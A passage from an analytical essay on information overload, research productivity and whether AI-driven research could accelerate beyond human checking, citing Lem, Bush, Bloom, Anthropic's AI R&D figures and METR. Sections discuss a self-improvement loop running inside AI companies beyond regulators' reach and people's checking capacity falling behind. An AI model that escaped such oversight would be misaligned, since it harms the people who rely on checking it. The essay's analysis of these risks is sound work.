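Read's own evidence doesn't support his conclusion that society should leave all creative energies uninhibited. He lists telephone calls around the world, flights from Seattle to Baltimore and natural gas piped from Texas to New York among the achievements of people who had been "left free to try". In 1958 federal agencies regulated all three industries, including the airlines' routes and fares, so government officials were part of the division of knowledge he admired.

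### Routines that save thought

Hayek quotes the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilization advances as people learn to perform more of its important operations without thinking about them. Whitehead gave the example of dividing one large number by another, which was a task for skilled mathematicians before Europeans adopted Arabic numerals. By the early twentieth century, schools had taught it to much of the population of western Europe. The pupils were no cleverer than the ancient Greeks, but their notation reduced the amount of thought that division required.

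A good notation can also make checking easier. A person can test whether 347 × 26 = 9,022 by adding the digits of each number until one digit is left. The first two numbers give 5 and 8, whose product is 40, which reduces to 4. The digits of 9,022 also reduce to 4, so the answer passes. The test takes a few seconds and catches about eight out of nine random errors, but it misses swapped digits, so 9,202 would also pass. A routine like this is better evidence than Read's pencil for the view that capacity grows with the load, because the calculation and the means of checking it improved together.

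Routines work only in the conditions they were designed for. In a 2006 survey of technology experts, published as Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, an official from the US Department of Homeland Security recalled a proposal to use a data standard for emergency deployments during Hurricane Katrina, even though there was no electricity or internet access. She expected non-technical backups to become more important even as people kept forgetting about them. This is a drawback of Whitehead's principle, since people who no longer think about an operation may not notice when it stops being suitable, and they may have lost the older skill that could replace it.

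### Complaints about too many books

People complained of having too much to read long before Lem described his megabyte bomb. The historian Ann Blair traces these complaints in *Too Much to Know* (2010). The Roman philosopher Seneca advised against owning more books than one could read. In the thirteenth century the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais lamented the number of books, the shortness of time and the unreliability of memory. Printing made the problem worse, and in 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the daily increase in books would bring on a barbarism like the one that followed the fall of Rome.

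Baillet's forecast failed, largely because scholars had been inventing ways to use books without reading them in full. Dominican friars in thirteenth-century Paris had compiled a concordance, an alphabetical index to the words of the Bible. Vincent himself assembled an enormous encyclopedia of extracts. In 1545 the Swiss physician Conrad Gessner published a bibliography of about 10,000 works, and later a guide arranged by subject. From 1665, learned journals also summarized new books.

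Readers who used these aids had to trust the people who compiled them. Gessner complained of people who relied on indexes and never read the books, and a compiler's mistake could end up in the notes of hundreds of readers. The digests also grew, and if a digest keeps doubling in length, readers eventually need a shorter version of it. A vast collection of historical examples by the Swiss scholar Theodor Zwinger more than doubled in length between 1565 and 1586.

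Blair's history is good evidence that feeling overloaded doesn't prove people have reached a limit, since they have felt that way for two thousand years. However, her evidence is mostly about absorbing information. Leaving a book unread does little harm, so scholars could take generations to develop their remedies. People may have less time to deal with a new pathogen or a faulty control system.

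### Tools for finding and thinking

In *As We May Think*, the American engineer Vannevar Bush (1945) argued that publication had grown far beyond people's ability to use the record, and that they still searched it with methods from the days of square-rigged ships. Bush had coordinated about 6,000 scientists during the Second World War. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity had been in print for a generation before they reached anyone able to extend them, and Bush thought similar catastrophes were happening all the time. He believed scientists needed a better way to find things rather than fewer publications.

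Bush proposed the "memex", a desk that would store a whole library on microfilm and project pages onto screens. Its essential feature was that the user could permanently link any two items by pressing a key. In his example, a historian studying why the short Turkish bow outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a history book, then branches off to a textbook on elasticity. Years later, the historian can still retrieve this trail of links and copy it for a friend's memex. Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers" who would make such trails for others.

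The search for information can keep up with the growth of the stock, for a reason that Bush illustrated with the automatic telephone exchange. The exchange picks one line out of a million without trying them all, because each digit narrows the choice. With ten times as many lines, the caller dials only one more digit. The work of finding an item therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so when the stock grows exponentially, the work grows only linearly.

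Reading can't be sped up in the same way. Bush imagined a user who added 5,000 pages a day to the memex, which would still take hundreds of years to fill. At two minutes a page, reading one day's additions would take almost seven days without a break. Following a trail through them would save much of that time, but the user would have to trust whoever chose what to leave out.

Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who had read Bush's article while in the navy, wanted to improve how people think as well as how they find information. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he accepted that human problems were becoming more complex and more urgent faster than population or output was growing, but he thought engineers could raise human capacity to match. He treated a person as one part of a system that also includes language, tools, methods and training. He showed how much depends on the tools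 by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing much slower.

Engelbart wanted the people who designed such tools to be their first users, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This is a feedback loop like Good's, except that it includes people. If capacity rises in proportion to the capacity people already have, it also grows exponentially and could in principle match the load. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Such tools have made writing and searching faster. It is much harder to tell how much they have improved people's judgement, and they have also multiplied the amount of text there is to judge.

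### Filtering and trust

Information takes up the attention of the people who receive it. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A manager with too many reports to read will therefore be worse off with a computer that prints more of them.

In *Information and Attention*, Simon turned this into a rule for designers. A new computer or department reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. In his words, it must be one that "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

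Suppose a ministry receives a million pages a day and must filter them for a minister who can read only 100. Each clerk can also read 100 pages and condense them into ten. Ten thousand clerks read the incoming pages, a thousand read the summaries, and two further layers of 100 and ten clerks reduce the pile to 100 pages. If the load grows tenfold, one more layer keeps the minister's reading at 100 pages, but the ministry needs ten times as many clerks. Filtering by people alone therefore runs into Lem's shortage of recruits. To keep up with exponential growth indefinitely, people would have to leave most of the reading to machines.

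They would also have to trust the machines or the clerks, because delegation saves attention only if checking the work takes less time than doing it. A reader who trusts a digest that replaces ten hours of reading with one saves nine hours. A reader who checks it against a third of the originals saves less than six, and one who rereads everything spends eleven hours instead of ten.

If twenty people use the same digest and one checks it in full for the rest, they spend 30 hours in total, instead of the 200 they would spend if each checked it alone. Auditors and drug regulators make delegation worthwhile in this way. But if the checker misses an error, all twenty people are wrong.

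### Why adoption is slower than invention

Forecasters usually plot what inventors can make, but most people have to deal only with what their societies adopt. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) used this point against Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned that self-replicating technologies were propelling humanity into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They pointed to courts, markets, governments and protest movements as the brakes. They recall that as late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. In their other main case, StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, earned its developer less than $1 million in licensing fees, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

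Societies can slow a technology, but they may not slow the most dangerous one. While nuclear power stalled, electricity companies kept burning coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of power. Brown and Duguid also included natural language processing among the inventions that people always expected soon but that never arrived. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, so a long run of failed predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail.

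The current version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as electricity did, through human institutions and over decades. They don't mean that its effects will be small. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of learning to use those products and reorganizing work around them. Factory owners, for instance, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories so that each machine could have its own motor, which took about 40 years.

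Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool sold by Epic, an American maker of medical records software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in an independent study. The example also counts against them. Adoption may have been slower than invention, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool by the time the independent study appeared.

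As machines take over more tasks, the two authors think a growing share of human work will be controlling them, which includes specifying what they should do and monitoring the results. A crane operator similarly directs a force much greater than any person's strength. They expect firms to keep people in charge partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. This is plausible when a firm notices the errors and loses money from them. But a bank whose software turns away reliable borrowers may never find out, and the borrowers bear much of the harm. The crane comparison is limited for a similar reason, because a crane operator can see where the load is, while the bank may not see its software's errors.

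Slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies, which can start using a new system as soon as it works. The loop that worries Chan and his colleagues would run there, largely out of reach of the customers and regulators who slow adoption elsewhere. In a November 2025 article written with members of the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if someone soon built and deployed AI able to replace people in nearly all work, it would not be a normal technology. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether such systems will arrive soon.

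### Who holds the resources

In *Life Before Earth*, the biologists Sharov and Gordon (2013) give a simpler reason for confidence. They argue that technology cannot compete with people because people control the resources and would not let technical agents take over. They see no danger to humanity until devices can fully reproduce themselves. The only self-reproducing artificial agents they knew of were computer viruses, which do real damage but cannot displace people. Brown and Duguid were similarly hopeful because any self-replicating machine would depend on its material environment.

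Sharov and Gordon also estimate that the complexity of human civilization doubles about every 20 years, based on Price's finding that scientific publications double every 15 years and on patents doubling about every 25. They expect this rate to remain stable, as the growth rate of genomes did for billions of years, but their own figures give reason to doubt it. They estimate that genomes took 376 million years to double in complexity, hominid brains took about 3 million years to double in size, and the number of Chinese characters doubled roughly every 800 years. These quantities are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the doubling time fell sharply each time a new way of storing or passing on information appeared. Sharov and Gordon think this acceleration is over and give sensible reasons, such as falling populations and environmental problems, but they don't explain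 why machines that do research could not start it again.

Their argument about resources treats "humans" as a single owner. But particular people and firms hold the resources, and one of them may hand a budget or a power supply to a machine because they benefit from it. A professor quoted by Pew Research Center said that people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent tells a passenger that "the computer won't allow it". Another respondent, the chairman of the Internet Society, was confident that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. This is reassuring only for machines that people don't depend on in Winner's sense.

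### What keeping up would require

People have a long record of adapting successfully, but that record doesn't limit how large a load they may face next. It also comes from centuries when most knowledge grew slowly enough for institutions to keep up. The first learned journals appeared about two centuries after Gutenberg's press. As in the Collingridge dilemma, a delay that long does far more harm when growth is fast.

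Proponents must also show that people's capacity to check and steer keeps pace with the load, since most of their best examples concern absorbing it. Suppose the load doubles every six years and better search and summaries let people absorb it at that rate, but their capacity to check it doubles only every ten years. If they start with twice the checking capacity they need, they will have none to spare after 15 years, and after 30 they will be able to check only half of what they use. They might not notice, because they would still have no trouble finding and using all of it.

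Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union made this kind of comparison in the Pew survey. He wrote that the science of how networks depend on one another was not growing as fast as the desire to build them. He gave no figures, and comparable figures are rare. A defender of the view could look for such figures in the time between a product's sale and its first independent test, or between the discovery of a harm and an effective limit on it.

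## Is growth speeding up or slowing down?

The answer depends on which of three quantities is measured: the volume of published research, the progress each researcher makes, or the capability of machines. These can move in different directions, though forecasters often treat them as one. If a country doubles its number of scientists, and each publishes as much as before but makes half as many discoveries, the volume of research doubles while the yearly number of discoveries stays the same.

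Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the course of technological change. This is fair criticism of forecasts for the distant future, but researchers have measured all three quantities, and their measurements rule out some accounts of the past.

### The volume of published research

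*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) gives the most thorough count. It combines four databases of publications, the longest of which goes back to 1665, and covers the years up to 2018. Over the whole period, the stock of publications grew by 4.1 per cent a year and doubled every 17.3 years. A single rate fitted the data badly, so the paper estimated a separate rate for each period.

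| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

These rates don't show a steady acceleration. The literature grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than it has since 1952, and it slowed in between, during two economic depressions and two world wars.

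Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's claim that science follows an S-curve. For all publications together, a single exponential curve fitted better than a single logistic (S-shaped) one, so they rejected the claim. In the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but a chain of exponential segments fitted much better than either. They did not test a chain of S-curves, which Price's later argument about one country following another would predict.

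They counted the running total of everything published so far, which hides a recent slowdown. Suppose yearly output has long grown at 5 per cent, so that the total is 21 times the latest year's output. If output then stops growing, the total still rises by 4.8 per cent the next year and by 3.2 per cent in the eleventh year. Their method could therefore easily miss a slowdown that began in 2010.

Yearly counts are better for judging whether growth is changing pace, and they show no change either. The biologist Mark Hanson and colleagues found in *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024) that the yearly number of articles indexed in both Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases, rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to 2.8 million in 2022. That is growth of 6.6 per cent a year, faster than the post-war average. But six years is a short record, and a few publishers produced much of the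 increase by publishing many special issues.

The number of papers could be growing because there are more scientists or because each scientist publishes more. Bornmann and colleagues think the first explanation is more plausible. They cite Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who studied over 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Later scientists were named on more papers than earlier ones, but they also had more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen.

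For much of the twentieth century, then, the number of papers and the number of people trained to read them probably grew at similar rates, so g − c was close to zero in the formula for when load overtakes capacity. Scientists as a group were not falling behind, even though each one could read an ever smaller share of the papers.

### Lem's forecast after sixty years

That balance lasts only as long as recruitment keeps up, and Lem expected recruitment to fail. His figure for journals is the easiest part of his forecast to test. He predicted a million scientific journals by 2000, though at his own doubling time the total would not have reached a million until about 2014. Michael Mabe, who worked for the publisher Elsevier, counted 14,694 active refereed journals in 2001. Lem's definition was looser than Mabe's, but no reasonable definition would explain a nearly seventyfold difference.

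The number of journals turned out to be a poor measure of growth, because individual journals can also grow. The online journal PLOS ONE published more than 30,000 papers in 2013. A forecast based on the number of papers would have been much closer, since Bornmann and colleagues found a doubling time of 14 years for the post-war period, close to Lem's 15.

Lem expected growth to slow between 1994 and 2034. About three-quarters of that period has passed, and growth has slowed in the number of scientists but not in the number of papers. UNESCO's 2021 science report put the world total at 8.85 million full-time researchers in 2018, 13.7 per cent more than in 2014. At that rate the number doubles about every 22 years, whereas Lem and Price reported a doubling time of 10 years.

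This is the kind of slowdown Lem predicted, but probably not for the reason he gave. Only slightly more than one in a thousand people worldwide were researchers in 2018, so there were still plenty of potential recruits. Price's argument about the cost of employing scientists explains a slowdown at this level better than a shortage of people does. National figures also support Price's argument. In the United Kingdom, according to Bornmann and colleagues, the stock of publications grew by 8.65 per cent a year from 1959 to 1983 and by 6.42 per cent afterwards, while the world kept to its post-war rate.

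The recent figures also suggest that the number of researchers no longer keeps pace with the number of papers. If papers grow by 6.6 per cent a year and researchers by 3.3 per cent, the number of new papers per researcher doubles about every 22 years. This is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different sources and only partly overlapping years. Even so, those who argue that capacity grows with the load can no longer rely on recruitment alone. They need better search, summaries and specialization to make up the difference.

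The number of papers published so far doesn't clearly support either a stall or runaway growth. If the yearly count stayed flat for a decade, without a war or a collapse in research budgets, that would be good evidence that Price and Lem were right. Growth that stayed well above the nineteenth-century rate would suggest that output is accelerating, but not necessarily knowledge, since software can now write papers and could raise the count without anyone learning anything new.

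### Research productivity and Moore's law

To find out how much researchers achieve, economists divide progress by effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb set out the standard version in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020):

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of researchers is calculated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, to allow for differences in skill and equipment.

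Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is steady growth of about 35 per cent a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort produced one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

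Chip progress did not slow during those four decades because companies hired more researchers to offset falling research productivity. Bloom and his colleagues also found declines in farming, medicine and a large sample of firms. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income growing at the same rate.

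Lem's rough figures agree with this surprisingly well. He estimated that the stock of discoveries grew at a constant rate, doubling every 30 years, while the number of scientists doubled every 10. By the economists' definition, research productivity then halves every 10 years, as it did for chips.

The decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so each unit of research effort in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as a unit had in 1971. Someone who asks how much new technology people have to absorb could reasonably prefer this measure. The economists use percentages because they want to know whether a fixed number of researchers could keep living standards growing at a constant rate, and their evidence suggests that it could not.

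### Why falling productivity doesn't rule out a runaway

Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, uses this research as evidence against runaway growth. He also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers used computers to design faster chips, which made computers better at designing the next chips. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

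But Intel's computers only helped its engineers, whose number grew far more slowly than the power of the chips. In Charles Jones's model, growth would run away if the chips did all the research, because λ is about five times β. Ignoring duplicated work makes λ equal to 1. β, the rate at which new ideas become harder to find, is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

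Chips improved so fast that a workforce made of chips would have grown more quickly than the problems got harder. This assumes that doubling the transistors would double the research, which is generous. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues estimate a β of about 3, so growth from the same loop would fade. Falling research productivity is strong evidence for Lem's stall while people do the research, but much weaker evidence about what happens once machines do it.

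Vinding also has separate evidence that hardware progress is slowing. The performance of the world's 500th fastest supercomputer grew exponentially until about 2010 and has grown more slowly since. Many machines are also near their physical limits. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90 per cent of their energy into useful work, so no invention can double their efficiency. However, his reply to the most obvious counterexample, the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs, is out of date. He wrote that this growth did not appear to have continued after 2018, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies achieved much of this growth by buying more chips, which conventional supercomputer rankings don't fully reflect.

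### The burden of knowledge

One reason each researcher achieves less may be that each has more to learn first. Benjamin Jones, another economist, proposed this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must train longer or learn a narrower field. Those who choose a narrower field have to work in teams with people who know the rest.

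Jones tested the idea on American patents. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they became less likely to move between fields, and the average number of inventors per patent went up. In a study with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, he found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years.

Other explanations fit each of these trends. Universities might keep young scientists in training longer because they provide cheap labour, and cheaper travel and email make teams easier to run. Jones's best evidence against these explanations is that inventors were more specialized and worked in bigger teams in fields where a new patent rested on a larger body of earlier patents. General changes in universities or communication don't easily explain why teams were bigger in those fields.

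Jones also estimated that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors typically became active in research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. For someone who retires at 65, this shortens a career from 42 years to 34, a loss of almost a fifth. The loss is worse if people have their best ideas young, and he found no sign that later innovators made up for the lost years by being more productive in middle age.

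This is the clearest measured case of knowledge outgrowing what individuals can absorb. People respond by working in teams, whose members together can know more than any one of them does. But specialists then have to spend time explaining things to one another, which would make each of them less productive even if nature had not become harder to understand.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

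A different test is whether new work still changes a field's direction. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the work it was based on. They counted three groups of later papers: those that cite only the paper itself (a), those that cite both the paper and its references (b), and those that cite only its references (c). The score is:

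(a − b)/(a + b + c)

If six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, but the average fell because people published so many more papers that were not highly disruptive.

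Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline came from faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so b and c are zero and the paper scores 1. Such entries were common for older papers and became rarer as record-keeping improved. Most of the original documents did contain references that the database had missed. A plotting error had also left these entries out of the published charts.

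A small share of entries without references can greatly raise the average score. Suppose that every properly recorded paper scores 0.02 and every entry without references scores 1. If 10 per cent of entries lack references, the average is 0.118. If the share drops to 1 per cent, the average falls by three-quarters, to about 0.03, even though the science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied to their critics in 2025 in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They left out papers without references, used the data and measure their critics preferred, and still found a statistically significant decline. They added that the critics' own statistical model also showed a decline. Their reply supports the direction of the trend but not the original figure of more than 90 per cent, which included the faulty entries.

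Even the direction is open to doubt, because reference lists have grown longer. A paper's disruption score falls when later papers also cite its references, so a paper with 50 references automatically scores lower than a similar one with 10. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. Researchers could largely settle the matter by checking the references of a random sample of old and new papers by hand and comparing papers with lists of similar length. Until someone does this, the disruption scores add little to the case for a stall, and the work of Bloom and Benjamin Jones is much stronger evidence. A lasting rise in progress per researcher, across several industries and without a matching rise in spending, would count against a stall, and AI is the most likely source of such a rise.

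### How fast machines are improving

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch believes that scores on the index began rising faster in early 2024.

The debate in 2026 was over whether progress had sped up again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview, a system made by the AI company Anthropic, might mark the start of an even faster trend. Todd found that the answer depended on the index. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version showed about six months of progress in two. His best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's version contains more programming tasks. AI systems may therefore be improving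 faster at programming than at other tasks, but one system's result on one company's index is weak evidence of a new trend.

A faster trend also wouldn't prove that machines were driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes speed from self-amplification. It models whether an improvement in one generation of machines leads to a larger or smaller one in the next, much as epidemiologists estimate whether each infected person infects more than one other. Progress can be fast without self-amplification, for example because companies hire more researchers, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Measuring it therefore requires data from inside AI companies.

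### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic began publishing such data in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants the public to see how much of its AI research is done by AI. Its index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

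Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

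The figures show rapid delegation, but Anthropic produced them itself from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A share of the work also cannot grow exponentially for long, because another fourfold increase would take it past 100 per cent.

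More importantly, the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI's spending figures have the same limitation, because they measure how much researchers used AI but not how much they gained from it. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise at the end came when staff got access to a new model.

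Anthropic's statements about speed are more modest than its index might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a later report on a single model, also found no sustained doubling of the pace.

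Yet Anthropic's staff had estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Both statements could be true. If AI makes half of a project four times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole project takes 62.5 per cent of the original time, making it only 1.6 times as fast. The fourfold figure is also very likely an overestimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and a survey of technical workers at several organizations produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

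Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusually close access to Anthropic and published its findings in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it.

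### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from public data. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. To find out, they multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
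- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates without outside help, but if it is below 1, the effects die away.

The calculation uses 1 for the return to research, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured in points on Epoch's index. The remaining number, the gain in research productivity from one extra point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

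The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent per point (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. The feedback is substantial but not self-sustaining, because each point gained eventually leads to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points including the first.

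This result is fragile. An average over 16 points would hide any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If effort grows at the same rate as before, that estimate implies a return of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, which even the average gain exceeds. But research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. And if the true gain in productivity was only twofold, it was about 4 per cent per point, well below the threshold under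 either estimate of the return.

Two of the researchers who wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their model still improves on arguments based on steep curves, because it shows which numbers researchers need to collect.

The loop might also speed up only some kinds of progress. AI is best at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until it depends on something AI cannot yet improve. They also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, so AI could improve rapidly at mathematics and programming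 while its effect on the rest of the economy grows slowly.

In September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam still saw no runaway growth. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is useful evidence against the claim that an explosion has already begun, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because a feedback loop can strengthen before its effects appear in the results.

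AI research also fits the pattern that Bloom and his colleagues found in other fields. If research effort triples every year while algorithms keep improving at the same percentage rate, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, far faster than it did for chips. Companies have made up for this by adding people and computing power at a rate they cannot sustain for long. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and ten more years of that would multiply it by more than 150,000.

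Machine capability therefore supports the runaway view more than the other two quantities do, but so far it has only grown fast, and that growth has required rapidly rising inputs. The case for the runaway view would be much stronger if independent researchers ran controlled trials inside AI companies and found that each new point of capability raised research productivity by more than the threshold. It would also be stronger if capability kept accelerating after growth in computing power had slowed. If growth in capability slowed too, AI would look much more like the extra staff that Lem thought could only postpone the crisis.

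## Can people still check what is produced?

Accelerating growth would matter much less if people could still tell good work from bad. Machines now write a large share of what people have to check in science, software and mathematics. Editors, programmers and mathematicians have begun to publish figures on how well they are keeping up.

### The limit of one mind

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed activities as different as typing and memorizing and estimated that people process roughly 10 bits of information per second in most of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second.

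An expert typist types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information (after "th", most readers would guess "e"), so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. This rate counts only choices that change the text, not variations such as how hard the typist presses a key.

The figure of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, nearly all of which has no effect on what a person decides. Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected that the brain also uses far more than 10 bits per second to control the body. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of the brain, but controlling the body doesn't help a reviewer find a mistake in a proof. The figure also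 ignores how hard a judgment is to reach, which matters more for checking. A verdict of "sound" or "faulty" is a single bit, so a reviewer could deliver it in a tenth of a second, but may need a month of work to reach it.

The estimate is still useful for comparing what machines write with what people could read. OpenAI's daily output of roughly 10¹³ tokens contains about 4 × 10¹³ bits, assuming four characters per token and one bit per character. Someone who reads for eight hours at 10 bits per second reads 288,000 bits, so reading the whole output would take about 140 million people. No one needs to read it all, since users read their own answers and much of the rest is intermediate work. But because people can't read much faster, checking can keep up only if more people do it, if each product takes less reading to check, or if machines take over some of the work.

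### More papers than reviewers

For *More Versus Better* (2026), the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* analysed all 6,957 papers submitted since 2021 and 10,389 reviews. Submissions had risen 42 per cent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while writing quality had declined. AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of both changes.

The editors identified this text with Pangram, a commercial detector, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. A detector can be wrong, and it doesn't measure the quality of the research behind the text. The editors' decisions are better evidence of quality. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that they reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely ask for a revision.

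Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a month, and such an increase raises its monthly submissions from 100 to 142. The queue then grows by 42 papers a month. After a year, 504 papers are waiting, and a new submission waits about five months before review begins. To stop the queue from growing, the editors would have to reject 42 of every 142 papers, or about 30 per cent, without review.

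Rejecting papers also takes time. If the same people screen and review, and screening a paper takes a tenth as long as reviewing it, screening all 142 takes as long as about 14 reviews. That leaves time to review only 86, so they have to turn away the other 56, or 39 per cent.

Extra papers do little harm to science as long as they are visibly weak, as those sent to *Organization Science* seem to be. The journal would be much worse off if machines began to produce weak papers that looked strong, because editors would then have to read further into each one or reject papers almost at random.

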